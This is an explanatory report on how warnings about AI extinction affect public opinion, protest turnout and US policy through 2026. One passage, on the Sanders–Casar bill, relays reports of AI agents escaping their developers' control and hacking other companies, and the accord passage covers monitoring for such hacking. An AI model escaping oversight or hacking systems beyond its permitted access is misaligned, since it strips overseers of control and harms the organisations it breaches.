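Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality. They ran three experiments, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6–7% of the scale's range.

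When Hoes and Gilardi asked the same question on a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, only about 3% of the scale's range, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 would probably have been significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

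Participants in the Oxford dissertation's study rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Of those who read the fearful article, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely to choose 1. The mixed article raised perceived risk less, and the hopeful one least. Feelings of fear seemed to explain most of the difference. The fearful article was also less credible to its readers than the others, which limited its effect. They may have been rejecting an unwelcome message, as people do in fear control, or just distrusting a one-sided article.

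In a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard, Nate Soares argued that advanced AI would cause human extinction. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

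The median answer was already 40–60% before the event and rose to 60–80% afterwards. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Of the rest, 29 gave a higher answer and 6 gave a lower one. People also became somewhat more confident in their estimates, averaging 2.72 on a five-point scale before the event and 3.02 after it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The two groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up to the experts. They may have found new arguments persuasive or deferred to a confident speaker.

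The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, and only about half of the 180 people present completed both surveys. There was no control group. Some attendees may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. The speaker also helped write up the results. The event evidently changed some attendees' views, but we can't tell from it how the same talk would affect a random group of Americans.

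Hou and colleagues found that people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively after reading about its dangers. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a change than no change, was over 147,000. The evidence that confidence in safety testing fell was weaker, with a Bayes factor of 37. The results were inconclusive on whether people worried more about humans losing control of AI.

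The result for safety testing is less certain than it looks because Hou and colleagues asked different safety-testing questions before and after the reading, always in the same order. For society, they asked the same question both times. If the later safety-testing questions tended to get more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The same problem affects the result for loss of control.

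### The effect of a nearer date

A deadline might make a warning more alarming, because people usually think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. Menon and Zhang tested this in March 2024. Some participants read that experts expected AI to replace workers in jobs ranging from software engineering to teaching by one of three dates. Others received no forecast.

Together, the three forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment, but an earlier date generally had no more effect than a later one. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs on its own, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than 2026. The university's article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which conflicts with the paper's abstract.

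If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. A comparison of two groups that size would detect an effect of *d* = 0.16 about four times in five, so Menon and Zhang could have missed a small effect of the date but probably not a large one. But their study was about jobs. A forecast of extinction by 2030 threatens people's children as well as their careers, and people can't prepare for extinction by retraining.

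### Whether extinction crowds out other dangers

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested this claim and found no consistent evidence of distraction. In their first experiment, headlines about existential risk even made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In the third experiment, that effect was smaller and not significant after correction.

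The best evidence for the critics comes from the second experiment. People who had read about existential risk rated immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale of how much they would matter if they occurred. After correction, this result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.051). But the same people, if anything, thought immediate harms more likely. The third experiment was larger and found neither effect. It included only Americans, while half of the people in the second experiment were British, so the effects could still differ between the two countries.

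Hoes and Gilardi also found that people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, similarly argue that concern grows when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people, but several of the researchers work for advocacy groups looking for a message that mobilises the public.

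Even if individuals can worry about existential risk and current harms at once, a regulator with a fixed budget may have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The evidence on this is not experimental. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis that found policymakers and the public were not ignoring current harms as talk of existential risk grew. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

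### Human-like descriptions

Critics also object to describing AI as something that thinks or wants, partly because such language may make people overestimate what it can do. If they are right, some of the fear that warnings cause may come from how the warnings are worded. Hou and colleagues tested this with seven or eight pages of fairly neutral articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos and products. The articles came in two versions that gave the same facts in different language. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them.

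The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues compared changes on 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control and whether AI will replace doctors. When they combined both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The results for chatbots alone were less clear. The evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one, whether AI will equal human teachers.

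Testing people after a single reading can't rule out a slow effect from years of hearing about machines that think. But a campaigner probably won't make a warning much less alarming by rewriting it in drier language, and a critic who wants calmer readers would probably do better to dispute its claims.

### Support for a remedy

All three articles in the Oxford dissertation raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the articles could have been due to chance. People who felt more afraid were more supportive, but believing that regulation would work seemed to matter more. This fits Bigsby and Albarracín's finding about response efficacy.

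In contrast, the fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, while feelings of hope reduced it. Someone who has just read that researchers and regulators are making progress has less reason to want a pause. A campaigner for a new agency might therefore want a more hopeful message than a campaigner for a pause.

The explanations for the articles' effects are less certain than the effects themselves. The author randomly assigned the articles, but not how afraid or hopeful each reader felt, so people who already favoured a pause may have been more easily frightened. The study also used only one article of each kind, so something other than emotional tone could have made the difference. The author acknowledges that this was a first study of its kind, done in a single summer, that it tested too many things without robust hypotheses, and that choosing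 the statistical analysis was difficult.

Menon and Zhang's result seems to conflict with the dissertation. Their forecasts increased concern about unemployment but not support for limiting automation, paying for retraining or introducing a universal basic income. The forecasts gave people no reason to think these policies would work, which may partly explain the result. It can't fully explain it, because the fearful article in the Oxford experiment dealt only with risks and still increased support for an agency.

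The remedies may explain more of the difference. A basic income would be expensive, and many Americans already had firm views about it. An AI regulator modelled on a familiar agency would cost most people nothing noticeable. Political views can also weaken the link between belief and support. According to the dissertation, Republicans tended to see higher risks from AI but were less willing to regulate it, so persuading them of the danger might not be enough to win their support.

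The other two warnings that changed beliefs provide little evidence about support for policy. At Harvard, the share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. However, people can agree with that statement and still oppose every proposed policy. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI policies in their second experiment, but their article reports results only for beliefs about what AI can do, how likely the outcomes are and how much they would matter.

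### How long the effects last

All five studies measured their results on the same day as the warning, so they can't show whether anyone still held the new opinion a week later. Research on other warnings has a similar weakness. Of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues classified by timing, 194 were measured within a day and only 27 after more than two weeks. The effects in the later group were no smaller, but those studies may have used longer or more intensive campaigns. If the effects of AI warnings fade, that could help explain why polls barely moved after the warnings of September 2026.

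People outside an experiment can also ignore a warning. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 to finish the task and excluded the 85 of 900 who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. This was sensible for studying how a text affects people who have read it, but it leaves out those who would have stopped reading after the first paragraph. Witte's model would predict the least change in those people.

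By 2026, almost all Americans must have heard that AI might be dangerous, so experiments now mostly measure the effect of one more warning on people who have already heard several. At Harvard, those who had heard the most warnings changed their estimates the least.

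## Why fear often fails to produce political action

In September 2026, a Public First poll for Politico covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. In each country, between 55% and 65% of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In Britain, even 55% would be roughly 30 million adults. Seven months earlier, campaigners marched through London to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause in developing more advanced systems. The campaign group PauseAI (2026) called this the largest ever protest specifically about AI, and put attendance at more than 300.

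### Who has marched

Larger protests have followed. Roughly 1,000 people joined another PauseAI march in London on 21 November 2026, according to *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (ETV Bharat, 2026) and *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), which adds that PauseAI described the march as its largest yet. But *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026) reports only "hundreds" of marchers. Counts also differ for a San Francisco march on 11 July. *'Stop AI Race'* (Financial Express, 2026) reports about 400 people, while the Hindustan Times headline is *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. In Stockholm, several hundred people joined a protest whose organisers included a memory champion, according to *Hundratals demonstrerar* (Omni).

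If the figure of 1,000 is right, about one in 30,000 of the British adults who see a serious risk went on the November march. Most people never demonstrate for most of their opinions, but about a million people marched in London in February 2003 against the coming war in Iraq.

The movement is also young. Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that PauseAI UK's first protest, in 2023, had two people, and that tens of thousands signed up to the campaign within days of the extinction warnings of September 2026. Fear evidently made some people act, though mostly by signing up, which took a minute or two. If 20,000 people signed up and all the November marchers were among them, one new supporter in 20 marched.

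Turnout is a poor measure of extinction fear because people also march for other reasons. The July marchers in San Francisco were also angry about rents, job cuts and the environment. News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that when hundreds marched in London again on 5 December, they included groups opposing new data centres near their homes. A bookkeeper at that march complained to ETV Bharat about jobs, farmland, water and the rich getting richer, but didn't mention extinction.

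### Intending to sign and signing

The best measurement of the gap between wanting something done and doing something comes from a study of AI and jobs, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and offered each of them a choice of three Change.org petitions, one optimistic about AI and automation, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but about 3% of the sample signed, or one in 14 of those who had said they would.

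Some of this drop is due to the survey's design. The polling company would not let the researchers put the link next to the question, so it appeared on the final screen, after questions on other subjects. Some people may also have disliked giving up their anonymity, although Battiston and colleagues had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition to reassure them. And 3% of the American population would still be millions of signatures. But if so few people will follow a link to a petition they have just chosen, it isn't surprising that very few will spend a Saturday marching.

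Before the petitions, most participants read a short speech by an invented politician, while a control group read nothing. The optimistic speech predicted new jobs and promised policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined the two. The table shows each speech's effect in percentage points, compared with the control group.

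| Speech | Wanting politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to mobilise. But the pessimistic speech, the only one that might have frightened anyone, was also the only one that did not significantly reduce it. Given the group sizes, the margin of error for that speech's effect is about 2.5 points either way, so it could have had a small effect in either direction. The declines came mainly from people who had no clear opinion about AI and work beforehand. Perhaps a politician who says that all will be well, or that the future is uncertain, gives an undecided person a reason to wait.

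About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered another survey. By then the speeches no longer had a detectable effect on the policies people wanted. Half of these participants said they had become politically active on the subject or would, but mostly they meant talking to family, friends and colleagues.

### Pessimism and trust in democracy

Another study of AI and jobs, *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (2026), does suggest that pessimism discourages political engagement. Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs analysed survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most of the countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. According to a University of Vienna statement, people who held this view were significantly less satisfied with democracy and less engaged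 in politics, for example in discussions about technology policy.

Someone who has done badly out of the economy may distrust both AI and parliament, so the survey alone can't show that one attitude causes the other. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs therefore ran experiments in Britain and the United States. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces human labour, and others about one in which it creates jobs. The first group trusted democratic institutions less and was less willing to engage politically with AI. The gloomy story could have discouraged people, the hopeful one could have encouraged them, or both. The university's statement gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and the study did not investigate the psychological mechanism.

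These results are hard to reconcile with Battiston's, where the optimistic speech, not the pessimistic one, reduced willingness to act. One possible explanation is that Battiston's pessimistic speech included a promise to do something, and a forecast of lost jobs may be less discouraging when a politician offers to help. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a person can lose interest in discussing technology policy but still be willing to sign a petition.

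The gap that studies of jobs found between intending to sign and signing probably applies to extinction too, because it depends mostly on effort and forgetfulness. The effects of the different stories may not carry over. People who expect to lose their jobs can blame politicians for failing to protect them, which may be why their trust in democracy falls. Extinction would spare nobody, so it wouldn't divide voters into winners and losers. That could make people easier to unite, but it also means that no union or trade association has a special interest in organising them.

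### Whether people turn away from death

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which warnings would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

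The method shows which messages people prefer to others, but it can't show that extinction messages fail, because one theme has to come last even if all six would lead to mass protests. Nobody in the study signed or wrote anything. With only three messages per theme, the wording of each also mattered a good deal, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and several colleagues are campaigners, so they had a practical reason to want the right answer, but the result also supports the strategy they recommend. Even the winning theme has a weakness, because people in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

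Trippenbach and colleagues attribute extinction's poor results partly to terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. It holds that people manage their terror of death by believing in a culture that will outlast them and in their own worth within it. When reminded of death, they should cling harder to that culture and try to put the reminder out of mind. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about a neutral or merely unpleasant subject. Everyone then rates two essays, one praising their country and one criticising it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly.

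The evidence for terror management theory is weaker than it once seemed. A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments by Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and defensive responses of this kind. But journals prefer to publish positive results, which inflates such averages. In 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues reported that 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants, had repeated a 1994 version of the essay experiment and failed to reproduce the effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory. Defenders of the theory objected that some laboratories had tested fewer people than planned, and argued that the effect reappeared when those laboratories were excluded. Julia Haaf and colleagues then reanalysed the data under many rules for which participants to include, and found more support for no effect in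 most of their analyses. The failure concerns one experiment and doesn't refute the whole theory, but it makes terror management a weak basis for advice to campaigners.

The message test also fits the theory badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality. In the focus groups, people discussing the dangers to children kept returning to two teenagers who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. So people did not generally recoil from death, and they seemed to respond to deaths they could picture.

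Abstractness is therefore a better explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people engage more readily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced a hostile superintelligence. They add that most people underestimate exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years, but many people would guess far less. Someone who expects AI in 2031 to be a slightly better version of today's chatbots will find extinction far-fetched. But the message test did not measure how abstract each message seemed or what people expected of AI, so this explanation is also untested.

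### Doubting that action would help

Ioan Marc Jones, a spokesperson for Pull the Plug, which organised the December march, thinks many people are scared "and they don't know what to do about AI". The extended parallel process model predicts that people with this combination of fear and low efficacy will avoid the subject. Americans' low confidence in government regulation could also put them off writing to their representatives.

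Research on protest treats efficacy, the belief that the group can succeed, as one important factor among several. In a 2008 meta-analysis of why people join collective action, Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears found that this belief had a correlation of about 0.35 with taking part or intending to. Feeling that the group was suffering an injustice and identifying with the group had correlations of about the same size. A person may think a protest is unlikely to succeed and go anyway, out of anger or to be with friends.

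Low efficacy also can't explain all the results in Battiston's study. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, so most presumably thought intervention could do some good. They may instead have doubted that their own signature would bring it about, which is often a reasonable doubt.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why even people who agree on a goal may leave the work to others. Everyone enjoys the result whether or not they helped, so each person is tempted to free-ride. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of extinction is 10%, that a successful campaign would halve it, and that one extra marcher raises the campaign's chance of success by one in ten million. The marcher then reduces the chance of extinction by 0.05 × 0.0000001, or five in a billion. Someone with 40 years left to live has about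 350,000 hours, so an afternoon of marching gains that person an average of 350,000 × 0.000000005 = 0.00175 hours of life, or about six seconds.

A purely selfish person should therefore stay at home, however frightened. But across all eight billion people alive today, a reduction in risk of five in a billion saves 40 lives on average. A person who cared equally about everyone would probably think that worth an afternoon. Free-riding therefore better explains inaction among people worried about themselves than among people worried about humanity.

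People sometimes free-ride on protests. In an experiment before a 2016 march in Hong Kong, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some university students how many of their peers planned to take part. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go. But free-riding affects every large movement, including protests about wars, so it can't explain why protests about AI have been smaller.

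Stop the AI Race, which organised the July march in San Francisco, asks the head of each major laboratory to commit to pausing if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. This condition makes the demand easier to accept, since no company would have to stop alone. It also makes success harder for a protester to imagine, because persuading one company would not bring about a pause until the rest agreed.

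### Low salience and half-held beliefs

People can worry about something without ranking it high among the problems they want solved. In June 2025 Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Someone with one free evening a month for politics will probably spend it on a problem they rank higher.

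Politicians can keep an issue a low priority by ignoring it. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation were not prominent in party programmes or parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States. They suggest that parties look for divisive issues, whereas the speeches in their experiment drew people towards the balanced petition. If no party offers a policy on AI, worried voters have no obvious party to support.

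The events of September 2026 are some evidence that salience matters more than belief. The share of American voters who told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could put humankind at risk was about the same in October as it had been a year earlier. Yet in Britain, people joined PauseAI UK by the tens of thousands, and its next big march was around three times the size of the one in February. If belief was as stable in Britain as in the United States, something else must have changed, and the subject was suddenly all over the news. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that after Jacob Coxon's warning the message "clicks". The surge doesn't rule out efficacy as an explanation, because people may also have felt more hopeful about a pause once leading AI executives had supported a slowdown.

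News coverage did not draw large crowds everywhere. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people protested outside a software conference in the city on 17 September, during the same wave of publicity. The protest was on a Thursday morning, when most people have to work, whereas the July march was on a Saturday.

Another possibility is that many people don't fully believe what they tell pollsters. Across the six countries in Public First's poll, an average of 12% chose the answer that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Someone who really expected this would presumably do more than answer a poll. But people may choose the answer quickly, because they dislike AI or remember a film, and then not think about it again for months.

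Economists have found a way to test whether people who predict the end of the world believe it. In 2011, followers of the American preacher Harold Camping expected the Rapture on 21 May. Ned Augenblick and colleagues offered some of them a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, a few weeks later, after the predicted date. Nearly all of them took the $5. Members of another church, who did not share the prediction, were generally willing to wait for more money. Camping's followers evidently believed the prediction, which turned out to be wrong.

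A similar offer about AI would need a long delay, because few people expect extinction within weeks. It would also be a poor test of moderate fears, since someone who puts the risk at 10% still has a 90% chance of needing a pension and should save almost as much as before. It would be more useful for the 12%. If they valued money in 2040 as much as everyone else did, that would suggest most of them did not fully believe their answer. Free-riding could not explain the result, because nobody else can enjoy a person's savings for them.

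### Nuclear fear in the 1980s

Fear of mass death does not always stop people from acting. The closest precedent is the fear of nuclear war, another man-made catastrophe that might kill nearly everyone. On 12 June 1982, up to a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race. In October 1983, huge crowds marched in several Western European cities against new American missiles.

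*People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), a research review by the psychologist Susan Fiske, found that the typical American thought nuclear war would be horrific but was not very likely, and seldom worried about it. The typical American also supported a freeze on nuclear weapons but took no action to get one. Activists thought about nuclear war more often and more vividly, and had more faith that ordinary citizens could influence policy. Most of the studies compared people at one point in time, so joining a campaign could itself have given activists both the vivid images and the faith.

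The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton thought most people took no political action because they had suppressed their fear. Hiroshima survivors had told him how they stopped feeling anything amid the horror, which he called "psychic numbing". He later argued that people living under the threat of nuclear war numbed themselves in a similar way. This is difficult to test, because someone who has suppressed a fear looks much like someone who isn't afraid. Fiske's typical American, who considered nuclear war unlikely, may simply not have been very afraid.

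Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear fear was less abstract than fear of AI. Everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many people remembered the bombing of their own cities in the Second World War. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, with influencing public opinion and policy. But memory alone can't explain the timing, because people had seen the pictures for decades before the protests suddenly grew at the start of the 1980s.

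Politics had changed. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union had deteriorated, and NATO planned to install new missiles in Europe from 1983. Protesters therefore had a deadline and particular places to go. At Greenham Common, an air base in southern England that was due to receive some of the missiles, women set up a camp in 1981 that lasted 19 years. Churches, unions and older peace groups already had members, meeting rooms and mailing lists. In the United States, the campaign had one short demand, that both superpowers freeze their arsenals.

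Protest then declined, although the world's stock of nuclear warheads, one measure of the danger, kept growing until 1986, some years after the largest marches. By then the missiles were in place and the superpowers were talking again. People seem to have responded more to political events, and to whether protest had a purpose, than to the number of warheads.

AI campaigners have a simple demand, a pause, but they have had less time to build organisations and have no shared memory of an AI catastrophe. Data centres may give them places to protest, as air bases did for anti-nuclear campaigners. People travelled from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff for the December march, and some came to oppose particular data centres. Local opposition of this kind could bring in many more people, but the protests might end up being about electricity and water rather than extinction.

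### Climate distress

There is more evidence about emotions from research on climate change, which includes large international surveys. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published answers from 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. More than half said that climate change made them feel powerless, and a similar share agreed that humanity was doomed. Yet millions of people, many of them school pupils, had joined the climate strikes of September 2019, part of one of the largest protest movements in recent history. A generation in which many feel powerless can evidently still produce mass activism, although the people who felt powerless may not have been the ones who marched.

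Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,246 people in 32 countries. More anxious people had significantly worse mental wellbeing in 31 of the countries. They were more likely to do things such as saving energy in 24, but more likely to take part in environmental activism in only 12. Anxiety was much more consistently linked to feeling bad than to political action. Activism may be dangerous or unlikely to succeed in some of the other 20 countries, and turning off a light is easier than organising a campaign in any country. As in the nuclear research, the survey can't show whether the anxiety came first.

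The kind of emotion also seems to matter. Samantha Stanley and colleagues (2021) asked Australians in a national survey about their anger, anxiety and depression over climate change. Angrier people took part in more climate activism and had better mental health, whereas anxiety and depression were associated with lower wellbeing. Anger needs somebody to blame, such as a coal company or a minister. The organisers of the London march in December seem to have understood this, since they brought giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

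Climate activists often face the objection that people would have to fly less or pay more for heating. Miller thinks AI campaigners have an easier task, because they don't ask anyone to stop using energy. They only ask companies not to build the next generation of AI. A pause would indeed require little sacrifice from most supporters at first. But they can't pause AI themselves and see that they have done it, as a person who gives up flying can. They have to wait for several companies, and probably the American and Chinese governments, to act.

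## How public fear has affected elections and law

Frightened people can influence policy without joining a march, because politicians read polls and need votes. Public fear can also affect policy through campaigners, who quote polls to legislators, and through companies, which may tighten their own rules to try to avoid stricter ones from the government. This influence is hard to prove, because hardly any politician admits to following a poll, and one who cites public fear may have wanted the law for years and mention the fear only because it helps the case.

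Four questions help to decide whether fear led to a particular decision:

- Did the fear come before the decision?
- Did the people who made the decision cite it?
- What else could explain the decision?
- Does the decision bind anyone?

The timing of political decisions on AI is limited evidence that fear of extinction influenced them. Since 2023, about six in ten Americans have told pollsters that AI could threaten civilisation or humankind, so the fear came before every recent American decision on AI. But a belief that has barely changed can't by itself explain why politicians neglected the subject one year and rushed to it the next. Whether a decision is binding also matters, because a politician who wants to calm voters without annoying an industry will tend to choose voluntary measures.

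### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision.

The senators who led the opposition mostly raised concerns other than extinction. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the amendment, said the ban could let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. Tennessee had recently passed a law against using AI to copy musicians' voices. Many governors and state attorneys general, including Republicans, objected to losing power to Washington.

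The 99–1 vote is also poor evidence that nearly every senator was worried about AI. Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. Once the ban was certain to lose, its supporters had nothing to gain by defending it.

The vote kept state AI laws in force but gave nobody any new protection, and President Trump soon attacked those laws by other means. The Independent quotes his executive order of December 2025, which called for "a minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state ones. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered "onerous". Senators responded with a bill to block federal spending on carrying out the order. AIP's *States' Right to Regulate AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists ten co-sponsors, none of them Republican. Five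 months earlier, all but one of the Republican senators had voted to let states keep their laws, but they were evidently unwilling to oppose their own president over AI.

Congress still had not overridden state AI laws by the November 2026 midterm elections. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) reports that Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, expected Democrats to refuse any bill that broadly overrode state laws and Trump to refuse any bill that didn't. Another panellist, Joel Thayer, said that since the 2025 fight, opponents had attacked even narrow proposals as "a gift to big tech" before anyone discussed the details. This is a lasting effect of public distrust of technology companies in general.

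### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded to the fear of extinction with a bill to ban superintelligence, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution.

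Sanders and Casar justified their legislation by citing the danger of AI more than the public's fear of it. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Sanders calling AI "an existential threat to humanity". Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists AI agents that had escaped their developers' control and hacked other companies. It also quotes AI companies' old promises to stop if their systems became unsafe, but doesn't mention any polls.

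Sanders had also been worried for some time. In The Independent's article, he says that machines taking over, as in films and novels, is "not quite so outrageous a concept". In March 2026 he introduced the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would halt building until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The findings in a draft, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), open with experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences". So Sanders and the public may have been responding separately to the same warnings.

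Public fear better explains why other politicians joined in. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that possible 2028 presidential candidates had hurried to publish AI plans in the preceding weeks. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Politicians who hope to run in two years have a reason to look prepared, even if voters' opinions haven't changed much.

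The bill's reach would depend heavily on its definition of superintelligence, which its sponsors have described in different ways. In the September statement, a system counts if it exceeds human abilities "across most domains". In the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it need only match human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that the summary's wording covers AI models on sale today, which match skilled people at many programming and mathematics tasks. Under either wording, a system also counts if it could disempower humanity.

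The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress and has not become law. Unless it passes before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders and Casar will have to introduce it again. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, they wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if the party won both chambers. Democrats won both, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

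### Trump's dismissal and the White House accord

The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He said it would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that he would not stifle it. He also announced that official documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake.

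Trump's speech is good evidence that widespread fear is not enough to change policy. Most voters thought AI could put humankind at risk, but the president still promised more AI. He had economic reasons, and supporters of rapid development argue that China would keep developing AI if the United States slowed down. Dismissing the fear also carries little political risk for a president, because hardly anyone votes on it.

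A week later, on 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team will check these controls, and an independent auditor will assess them. A board committee will receive the reports and ensure that any problems are fixed.

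*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Those failures could have led to an accord even if the public had taken no interest. But the companies do promise in the text to develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the promises should give people more confidence. The companies also had their own motive, since a voluntary promise may help prevent a law.

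NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and that it doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. A company could choose a lenient auditor, ignore the report and still call itself a signatory. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, described it as a statement of principles. Under ordinary consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive their customers, so a company that publicly broke its promises might get into trouble if the commission chose to pursue it.

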